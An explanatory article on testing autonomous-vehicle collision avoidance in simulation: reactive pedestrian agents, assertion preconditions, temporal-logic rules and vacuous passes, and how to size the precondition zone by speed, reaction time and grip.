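# Testing a self-driving car's collision avoidance with simulated pedestrians who cross the road

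## What a simulated road test is and why pedestrians are programmed to cross

A simulated road test runs a self-driving car's software on a virtual street and checks how the software responds. Developers use these tests for situations that are too dangerous or too expensive to stage with a real car, such as a pedestrian stepping out in front of it.

In one such test, a car drives at 20 mph, or 9 metres per second, along a straight two-lane road 99 metres long. A pedestrian walks along the pavement at about 3 mph, then turns and steps off the kerb into the car's lane. The tester wants to know whether the car will brake or steer in time to avoid a collision. The result is useful only if the pedestrian steps out at the right moment. If the car is still far away, it can carry on as before, and the tester learns nothing about collision avoidance. If the car is almost level with the pedestrian,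 it can't stop in time, so a collision isn't evidence of a software fault. The car covers the whole road in eleven seconds, so the right moment is brief, and a pedestrian who moves at random will often miss it.

In *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2019) proposed, as a remedy, programming the pedestrians to keep track of the car and cross when it comes near. The team worked at the University of Bristol and the University of the West of England, and the 99-metre street comes from their experiment. Their stand-in car held its speed and never braked, because they were measuring how often the pedestrians produced a usable test, not how well a real driving system would cope.

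### The parts of a testbench

The vehicle under test is, strictly speaking, the driving software being tested, called the "design under verification" in the Bristol papers. The rest of the simulation is the testbench, the code that creates the car's surroundings, records what happens and checks the car's response. The driving software gets all its information from the testbench.

A test begins with an experiment specification, which defines the road, the conditions, the road users and what those road users will do. The simulator uses this to run a virtual street. A link that Chance and colleagues call the vehicle behaviour interface sends updates about the street to the driving software and returns the software's driving decisions to the simulator, which moves the car accordingly.

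A separate piece of code, called actor control, moves every other road user. A test agent is a road user that this code steers towards a testing goal. Here the test agents are pedestrians, and the goal is to get them in front of the car while it can still avoid them.

During the run, a database logs the positions of the car and all the other road users. Afterwards, an assertion checker tests the log against assertions, which are rules about behaviour written so that a computer can check them, and returns a pass or a fail. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2020), in the peer-reviewed version of the study, give traffic rules and social norms as examples of sources for these assertions. In an example of a fail from lecture slides by Eder, a co-author of the study (*Gaining Confidence in the Correctness of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*), the checker found a collision with agent number 37, a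 cyclist, more than eight seconds into the run.

The last part is the coverage record, which lists the lines of code that have run, the requirements that the tests have exercised, and the assertions that at least one test has activated. Without this record, testers couldn't tell whether a thousand passes came from varied tests or from repeating the same easy one.

Testers also distinguish a scene from a scenario. A scene is a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, including the street furniture and the weather, such as a pedestrian standing at the kerb with a car thirty metres away. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, such as the pedestrian stepping off the kerb and the car braking to a halt. The simulator moves from one scene to the next in time steps called ticks. In the Bristol study a tick lasts one second, which is coarse because the car travels 9 metres in that time, twice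 its own length, while the pedestrian covers about 1.4 metres.

### Why a fixed script may miss

Testers can check some systems by supplying a list of inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers. A self-driving car needs a different kind of test. Chance and colleagues class it as a "responder", meaning that it reacts to its surroundings as it travels to a destination. Each reaction changes the situation for everyone else, so the next input should depend on what the car has just done.

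Suppose an engineer scripts a pedestrian to step out five seconds after the test starts. A car travelling at 9 metres per second has gone 45 metres by then, and suppose this leaves it just enough room to avoid a collision. If a new version of the software drives the same street at 7 metres per second, the car has gone only 35 metres when the pedestrian steps out. With ten more metres to spare, it may not need to brake at all. The checker would then still report no collision, even though the test never exercised the code the engineer meant to check.

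*Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) is a follow-up from Bristol. It notes that the reaction to a given stimulus may vary over time and between vehicles, so a test cannot rely on a predetermined reaction and has to adjust while it runs. Eder concludes that because the car will meet people with their own goals and perceptions, its test environment should contain something similar.

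The argument for reactive pedestrians is weaker in the Bristol experiment. The car there drives in a straight line at a constant 9 metres per second, so the right moment to cross can be calculated from the starting positions, and a pedestrian who crosses at a preset time would work as well as one who reacts. Reactive pedestrians become worthwhile when the stand-in is replaced by a real driving system, which slows down, swerves and behaves differently from release to release.

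### What the mileage figure shows

If developers tested only on real roads and waited for pedestrians to step out, they would need a long time to gather evidence about the worst outcomes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a self-driving fleet must drive to show that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Their benchmark is the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles.

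The calculation treats every mile as a trial that either ends in a fatal failure or does not. If R is the chance of getting through one mile without a failure, the chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. For a fleet exactly as deadly as the benchmark, R is 0.9999999891. To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse than that, its developers need a run of failure-free miles so long that a benchmark-level fleet would manage it only 5% of the time:

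0.9999999891ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. This is a lower bound because it assumes that nobody dies. With a single death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, according to Kalra and Paddock's formula for an imperfect vehicle. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Chance and colleagues cite the 275 million figure without mentioning that the miles must be free of failures, which makes the target sound easier than it is.

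The argument is older than self-driving cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complained that RAND had overlooked two aerospace predecessors, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, from almost 25 years earlier. In the same thread, Koopman objected that safety involves more than an average failure rate, since an acceptable average can hide particular areas of high risk, including negligent driving.

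Fleets have also grown a great deal since the report. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Its successor Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. That is enough to measure more common outcomes, and Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than its benchmark for human drivers. It is still too few miles to measure deaths, so the company does not yet publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes, which it could not expect to be statistically significant. The total also combines miles driven by many versions of the software. The formula strictly applies to one unchanged vehicle, so miles driven by an earlier version cannot be used to certify a later one.

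So road miles alone cannot settle whether a new release is safe enough before it goes out. Simulated miles cannot necessarily take their place. In a simulator that reproduces ordinary traffic, dangerous encounters are as rare as they are on the road, and most of the computing time goes to cars driving uneventfully down streets. Simulation is more useful when testers choose the encounters, for example by having a pedestrian step out in every run. But the share of runs that end in a collision then no longer estimates collisions per mile, because the tests don't measure how often real pedestrians step out. A thousand passed crossings would support the claim that the software handles this sort of crossing in this simulator, but they would not reduce the 275 million road miles needed.

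Waymo researchers used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver, who could only respond. The remaining 18% are one reason to put so much work into testing how a car responds.

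### From chips to robots to roads

The method comes from chip design, where checking a design can take up to 70% of the effort that goes into it, according to a figure cited by Chance and colleagues. Chip engineers use coverage-driven verification: one program generates tests, another applies them, a third checks the results and a fourth records what the tests have reached, so that the next batch can target what they missed. In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) applied this method to a robot that hands objects to a person, reasoning that robot code, like a chip, has many parts that are active at the same time. In *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) generated the tests with software agents, one of which played the robot's human co-worker. The car study used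 agents as pedestrians.

### Three ways to produce tests

An engineer who writes a test by hand decides exactly where and when the pedestrian steps out. Such tests usually produce the intended situation, and they give results before anyone has built an automated testbench. But each one takes an engineer's time to write and, like the five-second script, may stop working when the car's behaviour changes. In coverage-driven verification, Araiza-Illan and colleagues treat them as a last resort, for gaps that no other method will close.

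Random generation takes little effort and builds up coverage quickly in the early stages. In practice it is pseudorandom, so the same starting number, or seed, always gives the same test. Many of the tests are invalid, though, and many of the valid ones are uninteresting. Engineers can add constraints to get more useful tests. In the handover experiment of 2015, the team ran 100 unconstrained random tests and another 100 in which the simulated person always began by activating the robot. With the constraint, 87 tests instead of 33 triggered the rule that the robot must keep hold of the object if the person is not ready. None of the 200 tests triggered the opposite rule, that the robot must let go once its sensors show that the person is ready. In a few of the random tests, the robot received its start signal so late that the simulation ended before the checker could produce a result, which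 the engineers had not foreseen.

Model-based generation derives tests by exploring a description of how the system and its surroundings can behave. For the handover, Araiza-Illan and colleagues wrote a formal model of the robot, the person's side of the task and the sensors. A model-checking program then searched the model for sequences of events in which each of four requirements would apply. Four tests were enough to trigger all five of the experiment's assertions, including the one that 200 random tests had missed. The comparison is a little unfair to the random tests, since the team derived the four tests from the requirements they were meant to trigger. Someone also has to write a model that matches the behaviour it represents. Chance and colleagues classify their own method as model-based. Their model is the group of pedestrians on the pavement, each with a few rules about when to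 walk on and when to cross, and a test is what happens when those pedestrians and the car share the street.

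## Writing the collision-avoidance rule as an assertion with a precondition

The rule in the Bristol study is that the car must not hit a pedestrian who steps into its path, provided that braking or steering can still prevent the collision. Before a computer can check this rule, someone has to turn it into an if-then statement:

*At every moment of the test, if a pedestrian enters the car's path while a collision is still avoidable, then no collision follows.*

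The "if" part is the precondition and the "then" part is the expectation. A rule without a precondition, such as "the car never hits a pedestrian", would fail a car for collisions that no driver could have prevented. The precondition excludes those cases and lets testers identify the runs where the rule applies.

Whether a collision is still avoidable is hard to check directly, so Chance and colleagues use the pedestrian's position instead. They define a precondition zone, a short stretch of lane that starts where the car's stopping distance ends, and treat the precondition as true when a pedestrian enters the zone.

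Chip engineers write rules of this kind using the template "under *environment conditions*, if *trigger*, then *expectation*", according to *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021). The table shows the paper's chip example next to the pedestrian rule in the same form.

| Part of the template | Chip | Pedestrian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Environment conditions | The chip is not in reset mode | The driving software is in control and the car is moving |
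| Trigger | A request arrives | A pedestrian enters the precondition zone |
| Expectation | An acknowledge signal goes high within a set number of clock cycles | The car and the pedestrian do not touch while the encounter lasts |

The environment conditions and the trigger together make up the precondition.

### The rule in temporal logic

"At every moment" and "follows" are still too vague for a computer. Signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, makes them exact. For a run of 30 seconds, the pedestrian rule could read:

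□₀₋₂₅ ( inZone → □₀₋₅ ¬collision )

The square □ means "always", and the small numbers give the period in seconds. The arrow → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The term *inZone* is true when a pedestrian is in the precondition zone, and *collision* is true when the outlines of the car and the pedestrian overlap. The whole formula means that at every moment in the first 25 seconds, if a pedestrian is in the zone, there is no collision during the next five seconds.

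The five-second window is a choice. It gives a car that holds its speed enough time to reach the pedestrian, but the formula would miss a car that brakes to a crawl and bumps into the pedestrian after six seconds. The outer period stops at 25 seconds so that the log covers the full five seconds of every encounter. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) does the same with a simulated automatic gearbox. Its runs last 30 seconds, and it applies rules about the 2.5 seconds after a gear change only up to second 27.5.

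One wrong symbol can empty such a formula of meaning. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise this sentence: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the speed will go over 100 and stay above 100 for 20 seconds. One of them wrote:

◇₀₋₃₀ ( speed > 100 → □₀₋₂₀ speed > 100 )

The diamond ◇ means "eventually", that is, at one or more moments. A parked car satisfies this formula because its speed at the start is not above 100, which makes the if-then statement true at that moment, and one such moment is enough. Every other car satisfies it too, including one that always drives faster than 100. Similarly, if ◇ replaced the first □ in the pedestrian rule, a car would satisfy the rule as soon as there was one moment without a pedestrian in the zone.

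Such mistakes are common. In another study, 30 people from a university and from industry wrote rules with a graphical tool. Dokhanchi and colleagues ran an automatic check on 87 of the resulting formulas and found a logical flaw in 19. Five were always true or could never be true, nine contained a redundant part, and five had a part that made no difference to the verdict. The check finds only logical flaws, so the other 68 may still express the wrong rule.

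Industry has been slow to adopt these logics because engineers from many disciplines need to understand the specifications, according to *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019). The team, from Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology, let test engineers draw their rules as diagrams in Simulink, a modelling program the engineers already used, and translated the diagrams into temporal logic automatically.

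### Passes that contain no evidence

In logic, "if P then Q" means "either P is false, or Q is true". For the pedestrian rule, this gives four cases:

| Did a pedestrian enter the zone? | Did the car hit a pedestrian? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Pass |
| Yes | Yes | Fail |
| No | No | Pass |
| No | Yes | Pass |

The bottom row covers the pedestrian who runs out too close to the car. A pass is reasonable there because the car could not have avoided the collision, and it is also reasonable for a car on an empty street. But when a checker prints "pass" for three different situations, the total number of passes can be misleading. The Bristol stand-in car, which can neither brake nor steer, would pass every run in which the pedestrians stayed out of its way. A thousand such runs would give a thousand passes, and a real driving system would get the same score with its collision-avoidance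 code deleted.

The problem is called "antecedent failure", after the logicians' term for the "if" part of a statement, the antecedent. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), Beatty and Bryant gave the first formal definition of vacuity in 1994. Under their definition, a rule of the form "always, if p then q" suffers from antecedent failure if p can never become true in the system. Other researchers later extended the idea to any part of a formula that has no effect on the verdict.

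A tester usually wants to know about a particular run. For this, Dokhanchi and colleagues build a second formula, which states that the precondition never became true. For the pedestrian rule it is:

□₀₋₂₅ ¬inZone

A pass is vacuous if the precondition never holds during the period in which it could have affected the verdict. The checker tests for this on the same log. A pedestrian who enters the zone at second 27, outside that period, doesn't count. The check adds little computing time, because the work grows only in proportion to the length of the log, the size of the rule's formula and the number of if-then statements in it.

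One rule for the simulated gearbox forbade it to shift from second gear to first and back within 2.5 seconds. The check showed that 1,989 of 2,000 runs were vacuous, so only 11 had tested the rule. For a rule about staying in first gear after shifting into it, 1,994 of 2,000 were vacuous. These runs came from a program that was actively searching for violations, so a large number of tests and a clever generator do not prevent vacuous runs.

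A third gearbox rule had 1,996 vacuous runs out of 2,000, and its formula, as printed, has the same flaw as the speed example above. As worded, the rule requires the car to exceed a speed of 80 within ten seconds and the engine to stay below 4,500 revolutions per minute from then on. But the formula puts "eventually" in front of an if-then statement, so any car slower than 80 at some moment in the first ten seconds satisfies it.

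### Searching for the precondition first

An ordinary search program scores each run by its robustness, a measure of how far the run was from breaking the rule, and uses the scores to choose the next inputs. Because most runs are vacuous, testers can instead use a vacuity-aware search, which first looks for inputs that make the precondition true and only then for inputs that violate the expectation.

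Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2017), in *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report*, compared ordinary and vacuity-aware search on a car-engine model from Toyota. The rule required the mixture of air and fuel to stay within a narrow band from one to five seconds after any sudden change in the throttle. The team made 50 attempts with each method, using up to 100 simulations per attempt. With the same optimisation technique, the ordinary search found a violation in 9 attempts and the vacuity-aware search in 29. With plain random sampling, the gain was small, from 7 to 9.

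The team then forced the precondition to be true in every simulation, but this version found a violation in only 4 of 50 attempts. They concluded that on this engine the hard part was breaking the expectation, not activating the rule. The low count may also be due to their restricting the throttle to a single pulse to guarantee a sudden change, which left the search fewer ways to provoke a fault.

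Having pedestrians cross when the car comes near accomplishes the first stage. The Bristol design has no mechanism for the second, because its pedestrians aim to reach the zone, not to cause a collision. If they all arrive in much the same way, every test can be valid without any being difficult.

### Assertion coverage

Assertion coverage is the part of the coverage record that lists which assertions at least one test has triggered. *Model-Based Testing, Using Belief-Desire-Intentions Agents, of Control Code for Robots* (2016), a study of a robot that helps a person assemble a table, aimed for the tests together to trigger every assertion.

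Chance and colleagues call a test "successful" if it activates the assertion, whether or not the car then hits the pedestrian. Successful tests count towards coverage, but with a single assertion, the first one raises coverage from 0% to 100%. The study therefore also reports the activation rate, which it calls "accuracy". If one run in a thousand puts a pedestrian in the zone, coverage is 100% but the activation rate is only 0.1%. The activation rate indicates how much computing time it took to produce the evidence, whereas coverage only shows that some exists. Neither measures whether the successful tests differed from one another.

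### Turning the Highway Code into database queries

A real car has to obey many rules at once, and most of them exist only as prose. The Highway Code, the official guide to using British roads, contains several hundred rules and guidelines written for readers with common sense. Harper and colleagues developed a procedure for turning these into assertions.

One rule may need five to ten assertions, each based on a clause that makes a single demand. An engineer rephrases the clause as a question about behaviour that an outsider could observe, then writes the question as a logical statement. Somebody has to review the result by hand because there is no other practical way to check that the logic matches the English.

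Rule 163, for example, tells drivers not to get too close to a vehicle they are about to overtake. Testing this means measuring how far the car is from the vehicle ahead when the car starts to cross the centre line. The rule gives no distance, so the team chose the sum of the driver's thinking distance and the car's braking distance. The team then wrote the logical statement as a query in SQL, a standard language for searching databases. The database holds the outline of every vehicle at every time step. The query finds the time steps at which the car overlaps the centre line and compares its gap to the vehicle ahead with the required distance at each one.

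The pedestrian rule would work the same way. A query would find the time steps with a pedestrian in the precondition zone, then check whether the outlines of the car and the pedestrian overlap in the seconds after each. If no pedestrian entered the zone, the result is a vacuous pass, because there are no time steps to check. This is easy to notice if the checker reports the number of time steps along with the verdict.

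Harper and colleagues set aside clauses about a driver's reasoning, such as the advice not to assume that one can simply follow another overtaking vehicle, because nobody can observe an assumption from outside. Other clauses need a calculation. Under Rule 162, drivers should make sure the road is "sufficiently clear ahead" before they overtake, and how much clear road they need depends on the speeds of the vehicles and how sharply the driver pulls out and cuts back in.

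The team simulated three overtakes that began with an oncoming car 76, 58 and 36 metres away. The first was safe, the second brought the two cars within a metre of each other, and the third ended in a head-on crash. The checker compared each distance with the distance required for a relaxed, a medium and an aggressive driver. All three runs failed for a relaxed driver, including the safe one, while the near miss passed for an aggressive driver, who needs only 40 metres. The result for the same log therefore depended on an assumed driving style, which the rule doesn't specify.

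### Four types of assertion, and a confusing name

Harper and colleagues sort their assertions by when the condition has to hold. Each assertion has a reference point, a time step at which something relevant happens, unless its condition must always hold.

| Type | When the condition must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant condition | At every time step | The car stays below the speed limit |
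| Execution condition | At the reference point | No pedestrian is in the road immediately in front as the car crosses the line at the end of a side road |
| Pre-condition | Before the reference point | When the car enters a motorway exit lane, its indicator has been on for the previous five seconds |
| Post-condition | After the reference point | Once the car starts to indicate for an exit, it enters the exit lane within a set time |

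Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022) give the pedestrian example in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, where they apply the scheme to turning left at a junction. They point out that several assertions apply to a single manoeuvre. A designer may have proved that the car obeys each rule separately, and a simulation can then test whether it obeys them all together.

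Harper and colleagues use "pre-condition" differently from the Bristol pedestrian study. For them, it is something the car must have done before the reference point, such as indicating, and the car fails if it has not done it. In the Bristol study, the precondition is the event that makes the rule apply, and the car cannot fail if that event never happens. In Harper's terms, the pedestrian's entry into the zone would be the reference point, and "no collision" would be a post-condition. An engineer who confused the two meanings could fail a car because no pedestrian had stepped out.

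A checker can also apply a rule in the wrong place. A motorway rule makes no sense in a town, and a check for smooth braking is bound to fail when the car needs to accelerate. Harper and colleagues call the results nuisance failures. They propose preventing them by adding environment conditions, which restrict a rule to certain types of road, and by selecting the assertions that suit the situation. Nuisance failures are easier to notice than vacuous passes, because somebody will investigate a failure but has no reason to investigate a pass.

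### Traffic law as a test oracle

A test oracle decides whether a test has passed. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes one that works much like the Bristol assertion checker, with a separate verdict for each safety property and traffic rule. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) notes that most simulators built for testing a car's driving decisions have no explicit traffic rules. It adds road signs and automatic rule checkers to one of these simulators, MetaDrive.

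The most similar recent method to Bristol's is the test generator in *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026). It starts from Virginia's driving laws, written in temporal logic and split into a precondition and a postcondition, which is what the car must do when the precondition holds. The logic can express 110 of the 114 relevant properties in the state's traffic regulations.

Assertion coverage records only whether a precondition was reached. Saha and colleagues also count the different ways of reaching it. Where a precondition contains "A or B", their program creates separate cases for only A, only B, and both. For each case, it generates starting positions and routes that should lead to the precondition. During the run, it slows other vehicles ahead of the car and speeds up those behind so that they stay close enough to affect the test.

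The team ran 80 simulations on each of two driving systems. The simulations reached 12 of the 15 physically possible cases, compared with five for random placement with ten times as many vehicles. None of the rules involved pedestrians, and the experiment measured how well the tests reached the preconditions, not whether the driving systems obeyed the law.

One precondition required two vehicles to arrive at a junction in the same frame of a simulation that ran at 20 frames per second. No method achieved this, so the rule was almost untestable as worded. When the team changed "in the next frame" to "eventually", their generator succeeded, with the vehicles reaching the junction within 0.15 seconds of each other for one driving system and 0.4 seconds for the other. Another precondition required the car to overtake by using the opposite lane, which neither driving system would do. The vehicle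 under test can therefore keep a rule from ever applying. A very cautious car might do this with the pedestrian rule by slowing down so early for people on the pavement that hardly anyone steps out at a critical distance.

### Whether "no collision" is enough

Once the precondition is true, a car passes the "no collision" assertion whether it stops five metres or five centimetres short of the pedestrian, and fails whether it hits them at walking pace or at 20 mph.

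Checking even this simple expectation reliably depends on how often the simulator records positions. The Bristol car moves twice its own length per tick, so a checker that compared outlines only at the ticks could miss a collision with a pedestrian standing between two successive positions of the car. At 20 frames per second, the same car would move 45 centimetres between frames, and its successive outlines would overlap.

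*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) allows finer judgements by formalising 19 driving rules, each with a score for how badly the car breaks it. The score for hitting a pedestrian is the kinetic energy the car loses plus the kinetic energy the pedestrian gains. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car that has braked from 9 to 3 metres per second before impact would score roughly a ninth as much as one that hadn't braked.

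Other rules deal with near misses. One sets a minimum time to collision, calculated as if the pedestrian suddenly stood still and the car kept going. Another requires the car to slow down by a certain amount if it is approaching a pedestrian quickly and would come too close. Others set minimum clearances from pedestrians on and off the road. Three comfort rules penalize sudden changes of acceleration, hard braking or speeding up, and hard cornering.

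These expectations can conflict. A car that brakes as hard as it can for a pedestrian will break the comfort rules, and one that swerves may leave its lane. Chang and colleagues therefore rank the rules and give each broken rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. With four rules in strict order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The top rule outweighs the other three combined, 8 to 7, so following all the others can't make up for a collision.

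The team compared their ranking with human judgements of pairs of driving manoeuvres from 92 scenarios, and the two agreed in about 81% of cases. That is close to the practical limit, since a typical individual judge agreed with the majority about 84% of the time. In one disagreement, several pedestrians were walking close to the car. The ranking favoured a swerve to keep the minimum clearance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had closed the gap. Simulated pedestrians in a test are programmed to close the gap, so a clearance rule without a precondition about who moved towards whom would fail the car for the pedestrians' movements.

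Adding expectations also makes it rare for a run to pass all of them. In ordinary scenarios that included pedestrians, a simple rule-based driving program broke at least one rule in 86% of runs, and a program trained by trial and error did so in 98%. The runs came from a search for failures, so these aren't rates for normal driving. Still, when nearly every run fails, the verdict is about as uninformative as it would be if nearly every run passed.

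For the pedestrian rule, it seems best to keep "no collision" as the verdict and to record impact speed, smallest clearance and hardest braking alongside it. Testers could then see when a new release still passes but stops much closer to people than the last one did, without first agreeing on a clearance limit.

The expectation, however strict, applies only after a pedestrian has entered the zone. A car that brakes needlessly on an empty street never breaks the rule, and a car that never leaves its parking space passes every test. Harper and colleagues suggest separate performance assertions for this, since a driverless taxi has to complete enough journeys to cover its costs. The diagrams from Volvo and Chalmers suggest another solution. Translating them produces a table of preconditions and expectations in which at least one precondition must be true at any moment, for example one speed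 limit for third gear and below and another for all higher gears. The pedestrian rule could have a second row: if nobody is in the car's path or about to enter it, the car keeps moving.

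## Where the precondition zone begins and ends

In the Bristol study, the precondition zone is the stretch of lane between 12 and 21 metres ahead of the car. The near edge is the stopping distance, which is 12 metres at 20 mph according to the Highway Code. At 9 metres per second, the car covers that distance in 1.33 seconds. If a pedestrian steps out when the car is less than 1.33 seconds away, Chance and colleagues treat the collision as unavoidable and don't count the run as a successful test.

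The far edge lies one simulation tick (one second, or 9 metres of travel) further on, so the zone ends at 12 + 9 = 21 metres, or 2.33 seconds of travel. (The study places this limit 2.33 seconds ahead of the stopping distance, which must be a slip, because the 2.33 seconds already include it.)

This length suits a simulator with such long ticks because a person standing still in the lane is inside the 9-metre zone for exactly one tick as the car approaches. With a shorter zone, the car could go from too far away to too close between ticks without the checker detecting it. At 20 frames per second, a one-tick zone would be only 45 centimetres long, so for simulators with shorter ticks it is better to set the length in seconds of travel.

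A limit makes sense, but nothing about driving requires it to be exactly 21 metres. With a pedestrian 12 metres away, a human driver has about 6 metres left for braking after reacting. Stopping from 9 metres per second in that distance takes a deceleration of 9² ÷ (2 × 6) = 6.75 metres per second squared, which is an emergency stop. At 21 metres, the driver needs only 2.7 metres per second squared, which is firm but fairly ordinary braking. At 40 metres, the car is 4.4 seconds away, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second can cross the whole 6-metre lane in that time even if the car doesn't slow down.

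Leaving out the distant crossings has little effect on the test, because the zone moves with the car. If a pedestrian steps out early and then stops in the lane, the zone will reach them a few seconds later.

### The zone at higher speeds

Harper and colleagues fitted a formula to the Highway Code's table of stopping distances. With the speed v in miles per hour, it gives the distance in metres:

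stopping distance = 0.300v + (0.058 − 0.011v + 0.015v²)

The first term is the thinking distance, which the car covers before the driver brakes, and the part in brackets is the braking distance. At 30 mph, the formula gives 9.0 + 13.2 = 22.2 metres. The table uses the formula for 30 and 40 mph and keeps the Bristol zone's length of one second. The 20 mph row uses the study's own rounded figures.

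| Speed | Thinking distance | Braking distance | Zone | Time for the car to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 6.0 m | 6.0 m | 12.0 to 21.0 m | 1.33 to 2.33 s |
| 30 mph | 9.0 m | 13.2 m | 22.2 to 35.6 m | 1.66 to 2.66 s |
| 40 mph | 12.0 m | 23.6 m | 35.6 to 53.5 m | 1.99 to 2.99 s |

The zones for 20 and 30 mph don't overlap. If a tester kept the 12-to-21-metre zone and let the car drive at 30 mph, every pedestrian who activated the assertion would be too close for the car to stop in time, by the Highway Code's stopping distances. The testbench therefore has to recalculate the zone whenever the car changes speed. The Bristol team could skip this because their stand-in car drove at a constant speed.

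Recalculating the near edge from the car's current speed creates a loophole. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead on a street with a 20 mph limit. A car that keeps to the limit can stop easily, but 25 metres is inside the stopping distance of a car doing 40 mph, so its collision counts as unavoidable and the rule doesn't apply. The faster the car goes, the more collisions the rule excludes. One remedy is to calculate the near edge from the speed limit whenever the car exceeds it. Another is to add a separate assertion about speed, which would also have to cover cars that stay within the limit but drive too fast for the conditions.

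### Reaction time and grip

The Highway Code's thinking distance grows by 0.3 metres for every mile per hour, which works out at a reaction time of 0.67 seconds at any speed. That is an allowance for a person. A computer may need much less, and the brakes need more room on a slippery road. The near edge for any combination is:

near edge = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Here are some results for the Bristol car at 9 metres per second:

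| Driver and road | Reaction time | Deceleration | Near edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Code driver, dry road | 0.67 s | 6.75 m/s² | 12.0 m |
| Fast machine, same braking | 0.2 s | 6.75 m/s² | 7.8 m |
| Fast machine, very good grip | 0.2 s | 10 m/s² | 5.9 m |
| Highway Code driver, half the grip | 0.67 s | 3.4 m/s² | 18.0 m |
| Fast machine, half the grip | 0.2 s | 3.4 m/s² | 13.8 m |

The 0.2-second reaction time is an assumption, and a real system may take longer to recognise a pedestrian and apply the brakes. If it is about right, the Bristol zone excludes every crossing between 7.8 and 12 metres, even though a car that reacts that quickly could stop in time. At 30 mph the same calculation moves the near edge of the zone from 22 to 16 metres, and at 40 mph from 36 to 27. The excluded crossings are arguably the most interesting ones, because a car that reacts quickly would avoid a pedestrian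 whom a slower-reacting car would hit.

The near edge doesn't necessarily have to move to 7.8 metres. If it did, a car that reacted as fast as a person would fail tests that no human driver could pass. Whether it should fail them depends on how safe these cars have to be, which can't be worked out from physics. Testers could keep the runs between 7.8 and 12 metres and report them separately, without counting collisions there as failures. Those runs would at least show whether a new release has become slower to react.

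On a wet road, an unchanged zone has the opposite fault. If the grip halves, the braking distance doubles and even the fast machine needs 13.8 metres to stop. A pedestrian who stepped out at 13 metres would activate the assertion, the car would hit them, and the checker would record a failure that no software could have prevented.

### Swerving

The Bristol rule covers collisions that the car can avoid by braking or steering, but the near edge of the zone is based only on braking distance. This makes little difference at 20 mph. If the car has to move one metre sideways and can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared, the move takes √(2 × 1 ÷ 5) = 0.63 seconds, ignoring the time needed to turn the wheels. The car travels 5.7 metres forward in that time, which is about the distance it needs to brake to a halt.

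At 40 mph, a one-metre swerve takes 11 metres of road and braking takes 24, because braking distance rises with the square of the speed, while swerve distance rises only in proportion to speed. Where that swerve is enough, the near edge of the precondition zone would move from 36 metres to about 23 for a Highway Code driver.

There often won't be room to swerve. The pedestrian walks another 0.9 metres in 0.63 seconds, so the car gains almost nothing by swerving in the direction they are walking and has to pass behind them. If the pedestrian has just stepped off the near pavement, the car has to steer towards the kerb, where other people may be standing. A tester who wants to count swerves as a way to avoid a collision therefore has to check each time whether there is room, because a single distance can't show this.

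### How wide the zone is

The zone also needs a width, which affects whether a pedestrian in it is in danger. In the Bristol simulation, the lane is 6 metres wide and the car is 3 metres wide. If the car drives in the middle of its lane, its front covers the part between 1.5 and 4.5 metres from the kerb. If the zone covers the whole lane, a pedestrian who steps off the kerb into it will have walked between 1.9 and 3.3 metres when the car arrives, so the car hits every such pedestrian if it does nothing.

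If the zone is only as wide as the car, and the car is a more realistic 1.8 metres wide, the pedestrian needs 1.3 seconds to walk across it. Anyone entering the zone has at least 1.33 seconds, so nearly all of them get clear, but only just. The precondition would be met without a collision, and the checker would record a pass that isn't vacuous by the usual definition, even though the car did nothing to avoid hitting the pedestrian.

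To guard against this, the testbench can activate the assertion only when it predicts that the car and the pedestrian will collide if both keep their current speed and direction. The official crossing tests achieve a similar effect with a point of impact set in advance.

### The official crossing tests

Chance and colleagues compare their rule to CPNA-25 (Car-to-Pedestrian Nearside Adult), a test by Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe. The 25 means that the pedestrian would be 25% of the way across the front of the car at impact. Engineers time the dummy's walk so that this collision happens if the car doesn't react. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) now uses five points of impact for this test, from 10% to 90%, by day and by night.

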